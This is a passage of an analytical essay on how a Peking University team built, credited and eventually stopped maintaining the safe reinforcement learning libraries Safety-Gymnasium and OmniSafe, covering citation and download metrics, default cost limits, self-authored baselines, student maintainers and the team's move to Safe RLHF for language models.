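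A maintainer who spends a month adapting Safety-Gymnasium to Gymnasium 1.0 would help every user of the suite but probably couldn't get another NeurIPS paper out of it, whereas a month spent on a new method might lead to one. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) reviews significant contributions to existing packages as well as new packages, so a major upgrade might qualify there. A series of small fixes would be harder to publish anywhere.

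The same incentives encourage teams to build separate replacements for a neglected tool. *SafeRL-Kit*, a paper on a toolkit for safe autonomous driving, appeared in June 2022, the same month the Peking University team opened SafePO. It criticises "the previous code-base", apparently OpenAI's, for its old baselines, tightly connected parts and outdated version of TensorFlow. The OmniSafe paper repeats the complaint about TensorFlow. Each team could give OpenAI's neglect as a reason to build a new library, while a joint repair would have produced one library and fewer papers.

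### Citations, stars and downloads

The best measure of academic credit would be yearly citation counts for the 2019 OpenAI paper, the Safety-Gymnasium paper and the OmniSafe paper, all taken from one index on the same day, because different indexes count different things. Total citations would be misleading because the OpenAI paper had a four-year start. It is unclear how the three compare, including whether the newer papers now receive more citations per year than the OpenAI paper.

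Citation totals for individual researchers don't show how much they gained from maintaining benchmarks. Rankless' *Jiaming Ji*, an undated profile based on the OpenAlex index, lists 525 citations for 15 papers. It includes aerospace engineering among Ji's fields, so it may mix up people with the same name. It also seems incomplete, since DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists at least 16 conference papers by Ji. Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile of its 2024–2025 fellow, credits Yang with more than 5,000 Google citations across over 100 publications, but most of those publications are presumably about other subjects.

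Researchers who cite the new work can still cite the old. A researcher who runs PPO-Lag in Safety-Gymnasium has good reason to cite the 2019 paper for the original tasks and the method, and the 2023 paper for the environments. If the code comes from OmniSafe, its maintainers also request a citation of the JMLR paper in their README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms. OpenAI's paper may therefore have gained citations from the rebuild that it would have lost if nobody could run the tasks. It is unclear how many users cite both benchmarks.

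GitHub stars are easier to compare:

| Repository | Team | Stars | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Peking University | about 1,600 | July 2026 |
| OmniSafe | Peking University | about 1,100 | July 2026 |
| safe-control-gym | Toronto | 901 | July 2026 |
| Safety Gym | OpenAI | 591 | March 2026 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Peking University | 571 | July 2026 |
| SafePO | Peking University | 415 | July 2026 |

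Safety Gym, OpenAI's archived benchmark, still has more GitHub stars than Safety-Gymnasium, its most direct replacement, and in March 2026 it had gained ten in the previous 30 days, according to SourcePulse. This doesn't mean that more people use it, because a star takes one click and stays until the user removes it, so Safety Gym keeps stars from people who gave up on it years ago. OmniSafe has about twice as many stars as Safety-Gymnasium, although it needs environments like those in Safety-Gymnasium for training. Stars probably show how many people have noticed a project and found it interesting. They can still help a research team, since JMLR accepts them as evidence of an active community.

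Download counts are closer to actual use but can understate or overstate it. The figure of 718 downloads a month for Safety-Gymnasium comes from PyPI, so it excludes anyone who installs version 1.1.0 or 1.2.0 from source, including researchers who want the newest vision tasks. PyPI also counts downloads rather than people, so one researcher who sets up ten machines can add ten to the total. Someone who installs the Pittsburgh team's DSRL package downloads Safety-Gymnasium automatically, perhaps without choosing it.

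### Defaults that shape other people's experiments

A benchmark's maintainers influence other researchers mainly through defaults, the choices that apply unless a user changes them. The example program in the OmniSafe paper trains PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, and the example on the front page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation uses CarGoal1. A newcomer who copies either example starts with a simple robot driving to goals. The team calls Safety-Gymnasium "a standard API for safe reinforcement learning" and says it wants OmniSafe to help standardise the field's tools and methods.

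Much of what the Peking University team standardised comes from Ray and colleagues, including the constrained formulation and the cost limit of 25. The team kept that limit for every constrained method in SafePO and extended it to the velocity tasks.

A cost limit of 25 is much stricter on some tasks than on others. In Ji, Zhang and colleagues' results, unconstrained PPO has a cost of about 33 on DoggoPush1, so an agent that behaves like PPO would need to reduce its cost by 24% to meet the limit. On the Humanoid velocity task, PPO's cost is about 960, and the necessary reduction is 97%. A single limit makes experiments easier to organise and compare, but it doesn't represent the same level of safety on every task.

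The cost limit can also change which method looks best. On PointGoal1, CPO earns a reward of 20.5 at a cost of 27.4, while TRPO-Lag earns 19.0 at 22.9. With a limit of 25, TRPO-Lag wins because CPO exceeds it. If the limit were 30, both would comply and CPO would win on reward. In practice the team would have retrained both agents for the new limit, which would change the scores, but the small margin shows how much the ranking can depend on a limit OpenAI chose in 2019.

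Of the 38 Pittsburgh datasets, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, which is the clearest sign that other researchers have adopted the tasks. But Liu and colleagues tested each algorithm with three cost limits, so adopting the tasks did not commit them to a single default limit.

There is little evidence of how often papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the Peking University defaults. Awesome Papers, an online index, lists ten papers that use Safety-Gymnasium, but it doesn't record which limits, tasks or baselines each one uses, and it wrongly describes the suite as a dataset for "order matching". One of the papers is about "hard constraints" and another about "adapting budgets", so some researchers may be moving away from a fixed limit on average cost.

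### The authors' own methods as baselines

Four of SafePO's 16 methods come from papers co-written by members of the Safety-Gymnasium team: CUP, HAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lag. MAPPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method for several agents, comes from the MACPO paper.

The overlap is greatest in the multi-agent part of the library, which has only four methods. Yang co-wrote the papers behind three of them, including both that try to limit cost. In one chart, Ji, Zhang and colleagues also use MAPPO-Lag as the reference for multi-agent rewards. A researcher who compares a new safe multi-agent method with SafePO's will almost certainly have to cite a paper Yang co-wrote.

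This is a conflict of interest, because the people who choose the tasks and the methods to compare also have their own methods in the comparison. They could choose tasks that suit those methods or spend more time tuning them, but the published results don't look biased in their favour. On the 20 easier navigation tasks, CUP stays within the cost limit on 11, compared with 14 for PPO-Lag and 8 for CPO. On CarButton1, CUP's cost is more than five times the limit. MACPO exceeds the limit on four of the eight multi-agent tasks, while the simpler MAPPO-Lag exceeds it on one.

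Even when the scores are honest, the team benefits from having its methods in the library. Later researchers who run SafePO's full set of baselines will cite CUP even if it doesn't perform best, and running the full set is the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer who wants more comparisons. Of the eight single-agent methods in SafePO that try to limit cost, only CUP came from the team.

The team's best answer to concerns about uneven tuning is that other people can check its work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues say that they provide access to all metadata so that the community can verify their results. For OmniSafe, the team publishes its settings, scripts, raw data and training logs. If it had tuned CUP more carefully than the other algorithms, an outsider could look for the difference in the settings and repeat the runs.

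Openness is a good defence against false or careless results, but only if someone checks them. Repeating a full benchmark takes hundreds of training runs, and a successful replication is hard to publish. Openness is a weaker defence against biased selection. Readers can use the published code to check how well CUP performs on the chosen tasks, but not how it would have compared with a method the team left out.

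Researchers also commonly include their own methods in the benchmarks they build. OpenAI's benchmark included CPO, which Achiam had co-written, and the Pittsburgh team tested its own Constrained Decision Transformer on its own datasets. People who know a subject well enough to build a benchmark have usually published methods in it, and leaving those out would make the comparison less complete. A reasonable precaution would be to label a team's own methods in the results, so that readers don't have to identify them from the reference list.

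### From robots to language models

The team's most prominent safety project applies the constrained formulation to language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If people give only one overall preference, they have to decide for themselves how much harm to accept in exchange for a more helpful answer. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues described in 2023, they judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One set of judgments trains a reward model and the other trains a cost model. The training problem then has the same form as in Safety Gym:

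$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

Here $x$ is a user's request, $y$ is the language model $\pi$'s answer, $R$ and $C$ are the scores from the reward and cost models, and $d$ is the limit. The training program adjusts λ, the weight on cost, as PPO-Lag does.

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car. Detailed instructions have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while advice to call a locksmith has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, where a negative cost means the answer is harmless. With λ at 0.1, the instructions score 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the advice scores 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the model learns to give the instructions. When λ is above one third, the advice scores higher.

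The limit on average cost still has its old weakness. If the limit is 0 and the model gives the instructions a third of the time and the advice otherwise, the average cost is exactly 0, so the model meets the constraint even though a third of its answers are harmful.

Safe RLHF applies, on a large scale, the learned cost functions that Ray and colleagues had suggested. This adds a new difficulty, because another neural network predicts the cost and may be wrong, whereas Safety Gym's simulator can detect whether a robot is inside a hazard. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 166,800 preference records, some with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and others with a single overall judgment, so researchers can train models on either kind.

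Many of the same people brought the idea to language models, and six of Safe RLHF's eight authors also worked on OmniSafe. The team's Safety-Gymnasium paper cites Safe RLHF in its introduction as evidence that safe reinforcement learning can make language models less toxic.

Safe RLHF brought the team more visible recognition than the robot benchmarks did. The ICLR conference accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2024, according to Ji's website, and its repository has almost three times as many stars as Safety-Gymnasium's. The team now describes itself on its GitHub page as a group that works on aligning large language models. Peking University's project description, *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, lists Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails dataset among the main achievements of Yang's team. The Berggruen profile describes Yang as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of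 Artificial Intelligence, with a leading role in aligning Baichuan2 and two other models.

Profiles like these are promotional, and they don't show that the benchmarks led to the later appointments. The team also seems to have started work on language models before the benchmark papers could have built its reputation. It created the Safe RLHF repository on 15 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, one day before the date on the OmniSafe preprint and about three weeks before the NeurIPS deadline. The benchmarks more plausibly helped by giving the team experience with constrained training, which it could apply to language models while both papers were still under review.

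## What maintenance asks of students, and how long it lasted

Two people did most of the work on the Peking University software. Borong Zhang made more than half of the changes to Safety-Gymnasium, and Jiayi Zhou proposed about half of the changes to OmniSafe. The team released new versions of Safety-Gymnasium for seven months, kept changing the code for another nine, and dealt with most user questions until about autumn 2024. It has done little on either project since early 2025 but has not archived either.

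### Who the developers were

The Safety-Gymnasium paper lists all ten of its authors under Peking University's Institute for AI, with a footnote identifying Zhou as a visitor at the time. The OmniSafe paper names Jiaming Ji, Zhou and Zhang as "core developers" and gives student e-mail addresses for two other authors, Ruiyang Sun and Yiran Geng. Yaodong Yang is the corresponding author of both papers.

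It is unclear what positions Ji and Zhang held while writing most of the code. They may have been master's students, undergraduates or research assistants. According to Ji's website in early 2024, Ji was a first-year PhD student, and so presumably started the PhD in autumn 2023, just after the last release of Safety-Gymnasium.

Most of those whose later careers can be traced stayed in research. In 2026, Ji was still a PhD student at Peking University and a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Zhou had become a student at Peking University by May 2024, according to a GitHub profile under the name Gaiejj, and has since started a PhD. Xuehai Pan, who wrote some of Safety-Gymnasium's code, was a PhD student at Peking University in May 2024, according to Pan's GitHub profile. Zhang published with the group in 2024, but it is unclear where Zhang works now.

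### How much depended on one person

An early Ecosyste.ms record, probably from late 2023 or early 2024, lists 65 commits to Safety-Gymnasium by nine committers. Two are bots, and Zhang appears twice, with 37 commits (57%) under one e-mail address and one commit under another, which leaves six people. The table matches their commits with the changes they proposed.

| Contributor | Commits | Main work |
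|---|---|---|
| Borong Zhang | 38 | New robots and tasks, bug fixes, documentation |
| Jiaming Ji | 9 | Automatic checks, changelog, README |
| Xuehai Pan | 9 | Converters to and from Gymnasium, test settings |
| Jiayi Zhou | 4 | Wrappers, a bug fix, documentation |
| Weidong Huang | 2 | Camera images |
| Ruiyang Sun | 1 | Automatic restarts |
| Two bots | 2 | Updates of development tools |

Ecosyste.ms summarises such records in a "development distribution score", which is 1 minus the top contributor's share of the commits. A project with one contributor scores 0, and one with ten equal contributors scores 0.9. Safety-Gymnasium scores 0.43 (1 − 37/65), or 0.42 with Zhang's two entries combined.

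By 19 February 2025 the total had risen to 70 commits, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*. Even if Zhang made none of the five new ones, Zhang's share would be 54%. It is probably 56%, because Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/safety-gymnasium issues and pull requests*, which dates from about autumn 2024, also lists five pull requests from 2024, one of them opened by Zhang.

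If anything, the project depended on Zhang more than the percentage suggests. Versions 1.0.0, 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 added the vision tasks, the robot hands and most of the multi-agent tasks, and Zhang submitted all six pull requests behind them. According to the release history on Ecosyste.ms, Ji published the first five releases and Zhang the other seven.

Commits are a poor measure of effort, though. The repository has nearly as many merged pull requests (65) as commits (70), so a commit is usually a finished change, which might have taken an hour or a month. Zhang's correction of a typing error counts as much as the whole set of multi-agent environments. The count also leaves out training runs, writing the paper and answering questions. Zhou has only four commits to Safety-Gymnasium but shares first authorship of the paper with Ji and Zhang. The paper also covers SafePO, which has its own repository.

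OmniSafe depended on Zhou in much the same way. Zhou opened 55 of its 108 pull requests, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment / omnisafe issue stats*, an undated record that is probably from 2024. On the same page, Zhou accounts for 47 of the 50 items of team activity from the previous year. By then Zhou was, for practical purposes, the only maintainer among OmniSafe's ten authors.

### What happens when that person leaves

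When its main developer graduates, a group keeps the software but loses the person who remembers why the code is the way it is. Safety-Gymnasium's code is public, and any of its four PyPI maintainers could publish a release. However, Ji, Zhang and colleagues write that they stopped the Point and Car robots from oscillating by "meticulously adjusting the model parameters". A new student can look up the final values but may not know which others the team tried, or what went wrong with them. If the robots start to oscillate again under a newer version of MuJoCo, that student may have to repeat the experiments.

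The upgrade to Gymnasium 1.0 would be a harder test. It would affect Sun's automatic restarts, Pan's converters, and the vector environments, where Zhang had fixed a fault in the random seeds. Someone new would have to understand all three people's work before changing any of it, then check dozens of environments, most of them Zhang's.

Something like this happened in 2024, though it may not have involved anyone graduating. Zhang's last listed pull request, a README update, dates from around the start of that year. Ji and Zhou each opened one later. Users opened the other two.

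Both users had first asked the team for help. One wanted to copy an environment mid-episode, and later sent in code that did so. The other, aivarsoo, is probably Aivar Sootla, first author on the paper for Sauté RL, one of the methods in OmniSafe. This user asked how to design a navigation task efficiently, then requested Safety Gym's old method of filling in a list of settings, and later wrote that feature for Safety-Gymnasium. The team seems to have accepted both contributions, judging by the number of commits.

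Users can therefore take over some of the work, but they mostly add what they need for their own research. Nobody on that list offered to test all the environments with a newer version of MuJoCo.

### What the grants paid for

Neither paper names a grant for maintenance. Ji, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the National Key R&D Program of China and the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission. The OmniSafe paper acknowledges the same Beijing grant, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a sponsorship programme for young scientists.

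The acknowledgements list little more than the funders' names and project numbers, so some of the money could have paid people to answer questions. But if a funder had set aside money for upkeep, the team would probably have had a dedicated maintainer. Instead, the commit records show that the people who fixed bugs also wrote the papers.

### What users received

For about a year and a half, users of Safety-Gymnasium got reasonably good service. The team had closed 23 of the 25 issues listed in autumn 2024. Most were questions, such as how to render images on a server or where to find the reward formula for a task. One bug report had 16 comments.

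The team also acted on requests. In 2023, a user called liuzuxin, evidently Zuxin Liu of the Pittsburgh team, asked for a version of the environments that followed the standard Gymnasium interface. Pan wrote converters for this, and version 0.3.0 included them.

By contrast, the five newest issues for OpenAI's Safety Gym were all still open in Ecosyste.ms' undated list, *GitHub / openai/safety-gym issues and pull requests*. One came from a user who could not install the package.

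But in late 2024, unanswered issues began to accumulate at Safety-Gymnasium too. The table combines the autumn list with the count on RepositoryStats and an early 2026 copy of the group's GitHub page, PKU-Alignment.

| Date | Closed issues | Open issues |
|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 23 | 2 |
| 19 February 2025 | 23 | 4 |
| January 2026 | not shown | 12 |

Ecosyste.ms' summary, last updated in about September 2025, lists the average time to close an issue as two months. It counts only 22 issues, fewer than the site's earlier list, so some are missing. It gives no average for the nine issues from the preceding year, probably because the team had closed none of them. Those nine had seven comments in total, or 0.78 each, compared with 1.95 per issue over the life of the project.

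The two-month average is misleading because it includes only closed issues. If a team closes ten issues after 60 days each and then ignores the next ten, the average is still 60 days, even though half the users never got an answer. The average also stays the same after a team stops responding entirely.

The team was still maintaining the code that year, and merged two of the five pull requests that users and bots opened or updated. The pull requests it closed took about 14 hours on average. A busy team would plausibly keep accepting finished changes for longer than it kept answering questions, because accepting a change can take a few minutes, whereas a vague question about a rendering error may take an afternoon.

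OmniSafe's users got faster service. In its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the team promises to reply to questions within "2-3 working days". The team took an average of 27 days to close an issue in mid-2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / OmniSafeAI / omnisafe issue stats*, and 22 days for issues from the year before a later record. A reply can come long before an issue is closed, so these figures don't show whether the team kept its promise. By 18 February 2025 it had closed 99 issues and ten were still open, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe*.

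The issue statistics on Ecosyste.ms give a rough idea of the workload. In one year OmniSafe received 40 issues with an average of 4.45 comments each. That is 178 comments, or between three and four a week, including some written by users. Fitting this work around a degree may be harder than the count suggests, because a maintainer answering a question about a training run that fails after several hours may have to repeat the run.

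These records do not show how many hours Zhang or Zhou spent on the work, or whether they found it a burden. A high number of commits does not imply hardship, since a student who enjoys programming might make just as many.

### What the developers gained

The most obvious benefit was authorship. Zhang shares first authorship of the Safety-Gymnasium paper with Ji and Zhou, and it is the first conference paper in Zhang's DBLP record. For someone starting a research career, this is a large reward for work that often leads to no publication.

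Credit is shared less evenly than the label "equal contribution" suggests. Ji is listed first on both papers. The second author apparently did the most programming in each case, Zhang for Safety-Gymnasium and Zhou for OmniSafe. Other researchers normally cite both papers as "Ji et al.", so a reader who doesn't open the paper won't see the main developer's name.

The public code record partly makes up for this. OmniSafe's changelog, as copied by Safety CLI, lists each change with a contributor's name and a link to the code. It credits Huang with the model-based algorithms and Zhou with Sauté RL and several off-policy methods. An employer or future supervisor can inspect exactly what Zhou wrote, which is impossible with most ten-author papers.

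The developers also learned the subject by building tools for it. In May 2024, after a year and a half of work on OmniSafe, Zhou's profile still mentioned "currently learning" safe reinforcement learning and looking for collaborators on code and documentation. The experience was useful in other research too. Zhang's 2024 publications include the PKU-SafeRLHF paper, which applies the separation of reward and cost to language models.

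The software probably helped Zhou move from visitor to student, since it gave a supervisor very strong evidence of what Zhou could do. But Zhou might have planned to enrol all along, and the other developers' careers can't show whether maintenance helped, because there is no comparable group of students who did no maintenance.

### When the work stopped

The team's last GitHub release of Safety-Gymnasium was version 1.2.0, on 22 August 2023. Safety CLI lists a version 1.2.1 dated two days later, so all the releases came within seven months of the repository's creation.

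On 19 February 2025, the latest commit was nine months old. A separate record on Ecosyste.ms shows that the team pushed something on 27 February 2025, and for a long time that was the last recorded push. The early 2026 copy of the group's page shows a later date, 4 December 2025.

The December push to Safety-Gymnasium is weak evidence of maintenance, because a push may go to a side copy of the code and never reach the version that people use. Ecosyste.ms dates the last push to Safe RLHF, the group's language-model repository, to 24 November 2025, but beam's *Is PKU-Alignment/safe-rlhf still actively maintained?* (2026) dates its last commit to 13 June 2024. Both can be right if the later push went to a side copy. The December push could also have come from Dependabot, a program that suggests updates to the software Safety-Gymnasium depends on and uploads each suggestion to the repository.

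Work on OmniSafe lasted longer. Its latest commit as of 18 February 2025 was four months old, which dates it to about October 2024. Any later push must have come by 30 March 2025, because OmniSafe was not among the ten most recently updated projects on the group's page in January 2026, and the tenth was last updated that day. OmniSafe's last stable release, version 0.5.0, is dated 27 May 2023 on RepositoryStats and 4 May 2024 on Safety CLI, perhaps because one records the release on GitHub and the other the upload to PyPI.

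Both packages are becoming dated. The team tests OmniSafe on Python 3.8 to 3.10. Safety-Gymnasium still excludes 3.11 and requires exact versions of all six packages it depends on. In their paper, Ji, Zhang and colleagues listed OpenAI's requirement for an old version of numpy under the heading "Neglected dependency maintenance leads to conflicts", and their own users now face the same kind of conflict.

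People still install both packages. By mid-2026, pepy.tech, a site that counts downloads from PyPI, had recorded 93,769 downloads of Safety-Gymnasium, 2,746 of them in the previous 30 days. OmniSafe had 28,670 in total and 1,239 in 30 days. These figures include downloads by automated test systems, which may download a package every time someone changes code, so they can't be compared directly with the 718 a month that Ecosyste.ms reported earlier. Version 1.0.0 accounts for 43% of recent Safety-Gymnasium downloads, and all later versions together account for at most 4.4%. Most people who install from PyPI therefore don't get the environments Zhang added last.

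### Abandoned, finished or left for the next paper

One could argue that a suite is finished if it still works after three years without a release. A benchmark is supposed to stay the same so that scores from different years can be compared.

But the team itself listed unfinished work. In Safety-Gymnasium's README, the team says it plans to move large files to a cloud service so it can publish the newest versions on PyPI, and asks users to "stay tuned". Several algorithms in OmniSafe's README still have an unchecked box beside them. One of the two issues open in autumn 2024 was Pan's own request, from 2023, for automatic checks on the types of data the code uses. Safety-Gymnasium also needs upkeep because it may stop working when someone buys a new computer.

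"Abandoned" is also too strong. In July 2026 the group still showed both projects at the top of its GitHub page, and GitHub did not label either as archived. The group merged outside contributions after its own members had mostly stopped writing code. OpenAI is not known to have done the same for Safety Gym.

The third explanation is that the developers moved on to other research. The group's GitHub page now lists language models as its focus. In May 2024, Ji's profile, under the name zmsn-2077, listed an interest in coding and the alignment of language models, and Pan's listed the same topics as current work. Graduation doesn't explain the change, since Ji was still at the same institute two years later.

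The new subject can't be the whole explanation either, because the team started Safe RLHF in May 2023 and released four more versions of Safety-Gymnasium that month or later. Updates to the language-model code also stopped. The dates fit the publication of papers better than the change of subject. SafeDreamer's date in the table comes from GitHub's listing for safe policy optimization.

| Project | Subject | Paper accepted | Last sign of regular work |
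|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Robots | September 2023 | Release in August 2023, commits until May 2024 |
| SafeDreamer | Robots | January 2024 | Update in April 2024 |
| Safe RLHF | Language models | January 2024 | Commit in June 2024 |
| OmniSafe | Robots | September 2024 | Commit in about October 2024 |

In all four cases, regular work ended within nine months of acceptance. The last releases of Safety-Gymnasium seem connected to the paper's peer review. Version 1.2.0 came out while NeurIPS was considering the paper, and the notes for version 1.1.0 explain the "real-world relevance" of the Goal, Push and Button tasks. Such an explanation is unusual in release notes and may have been written to answer a reviewer, though this is speculation.

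OmniSafe may have had better maintenance for the same reason. JMLR, whose reviewers look for active users, took 16 months to publish the paper, and most of Zhou's busiest recorded year fell within those 16 months. The slow review may have given users an extra year of support.

Four projects from one group are a small sample, and the pattern has exceptions. The group was still updating Align-Anything, a much more popular project for training models on several kinds of data, in November 2025. Researchers also tend to stop work on a project around the time its paper comes out, for many reasons.

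The group still works on safe robots. SafeVLA, one of its most recently updated projects in January 2026, uses constrained learning to teach safe behavior to models that control robots using images and written instructions. Ji also co-wrote a paper that month on a new Lagrangian method for safe reinforcement learning, according to csauthors.net, an index of computer science papers. The team could well need environments like Safety-Gymnasium again, and the person most likely to repair them would be a student with a new paper to write.

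A newcomer to Safety-Gymnasium finds a NeurIPS paper, a promise of future updates and 12 open issues, and may need a week to discover that no one is likely to answer a question. The Munich project avoids this problem with a one-sentence archive notice, which lets users know what to expect and takes far less time to write than a new release.
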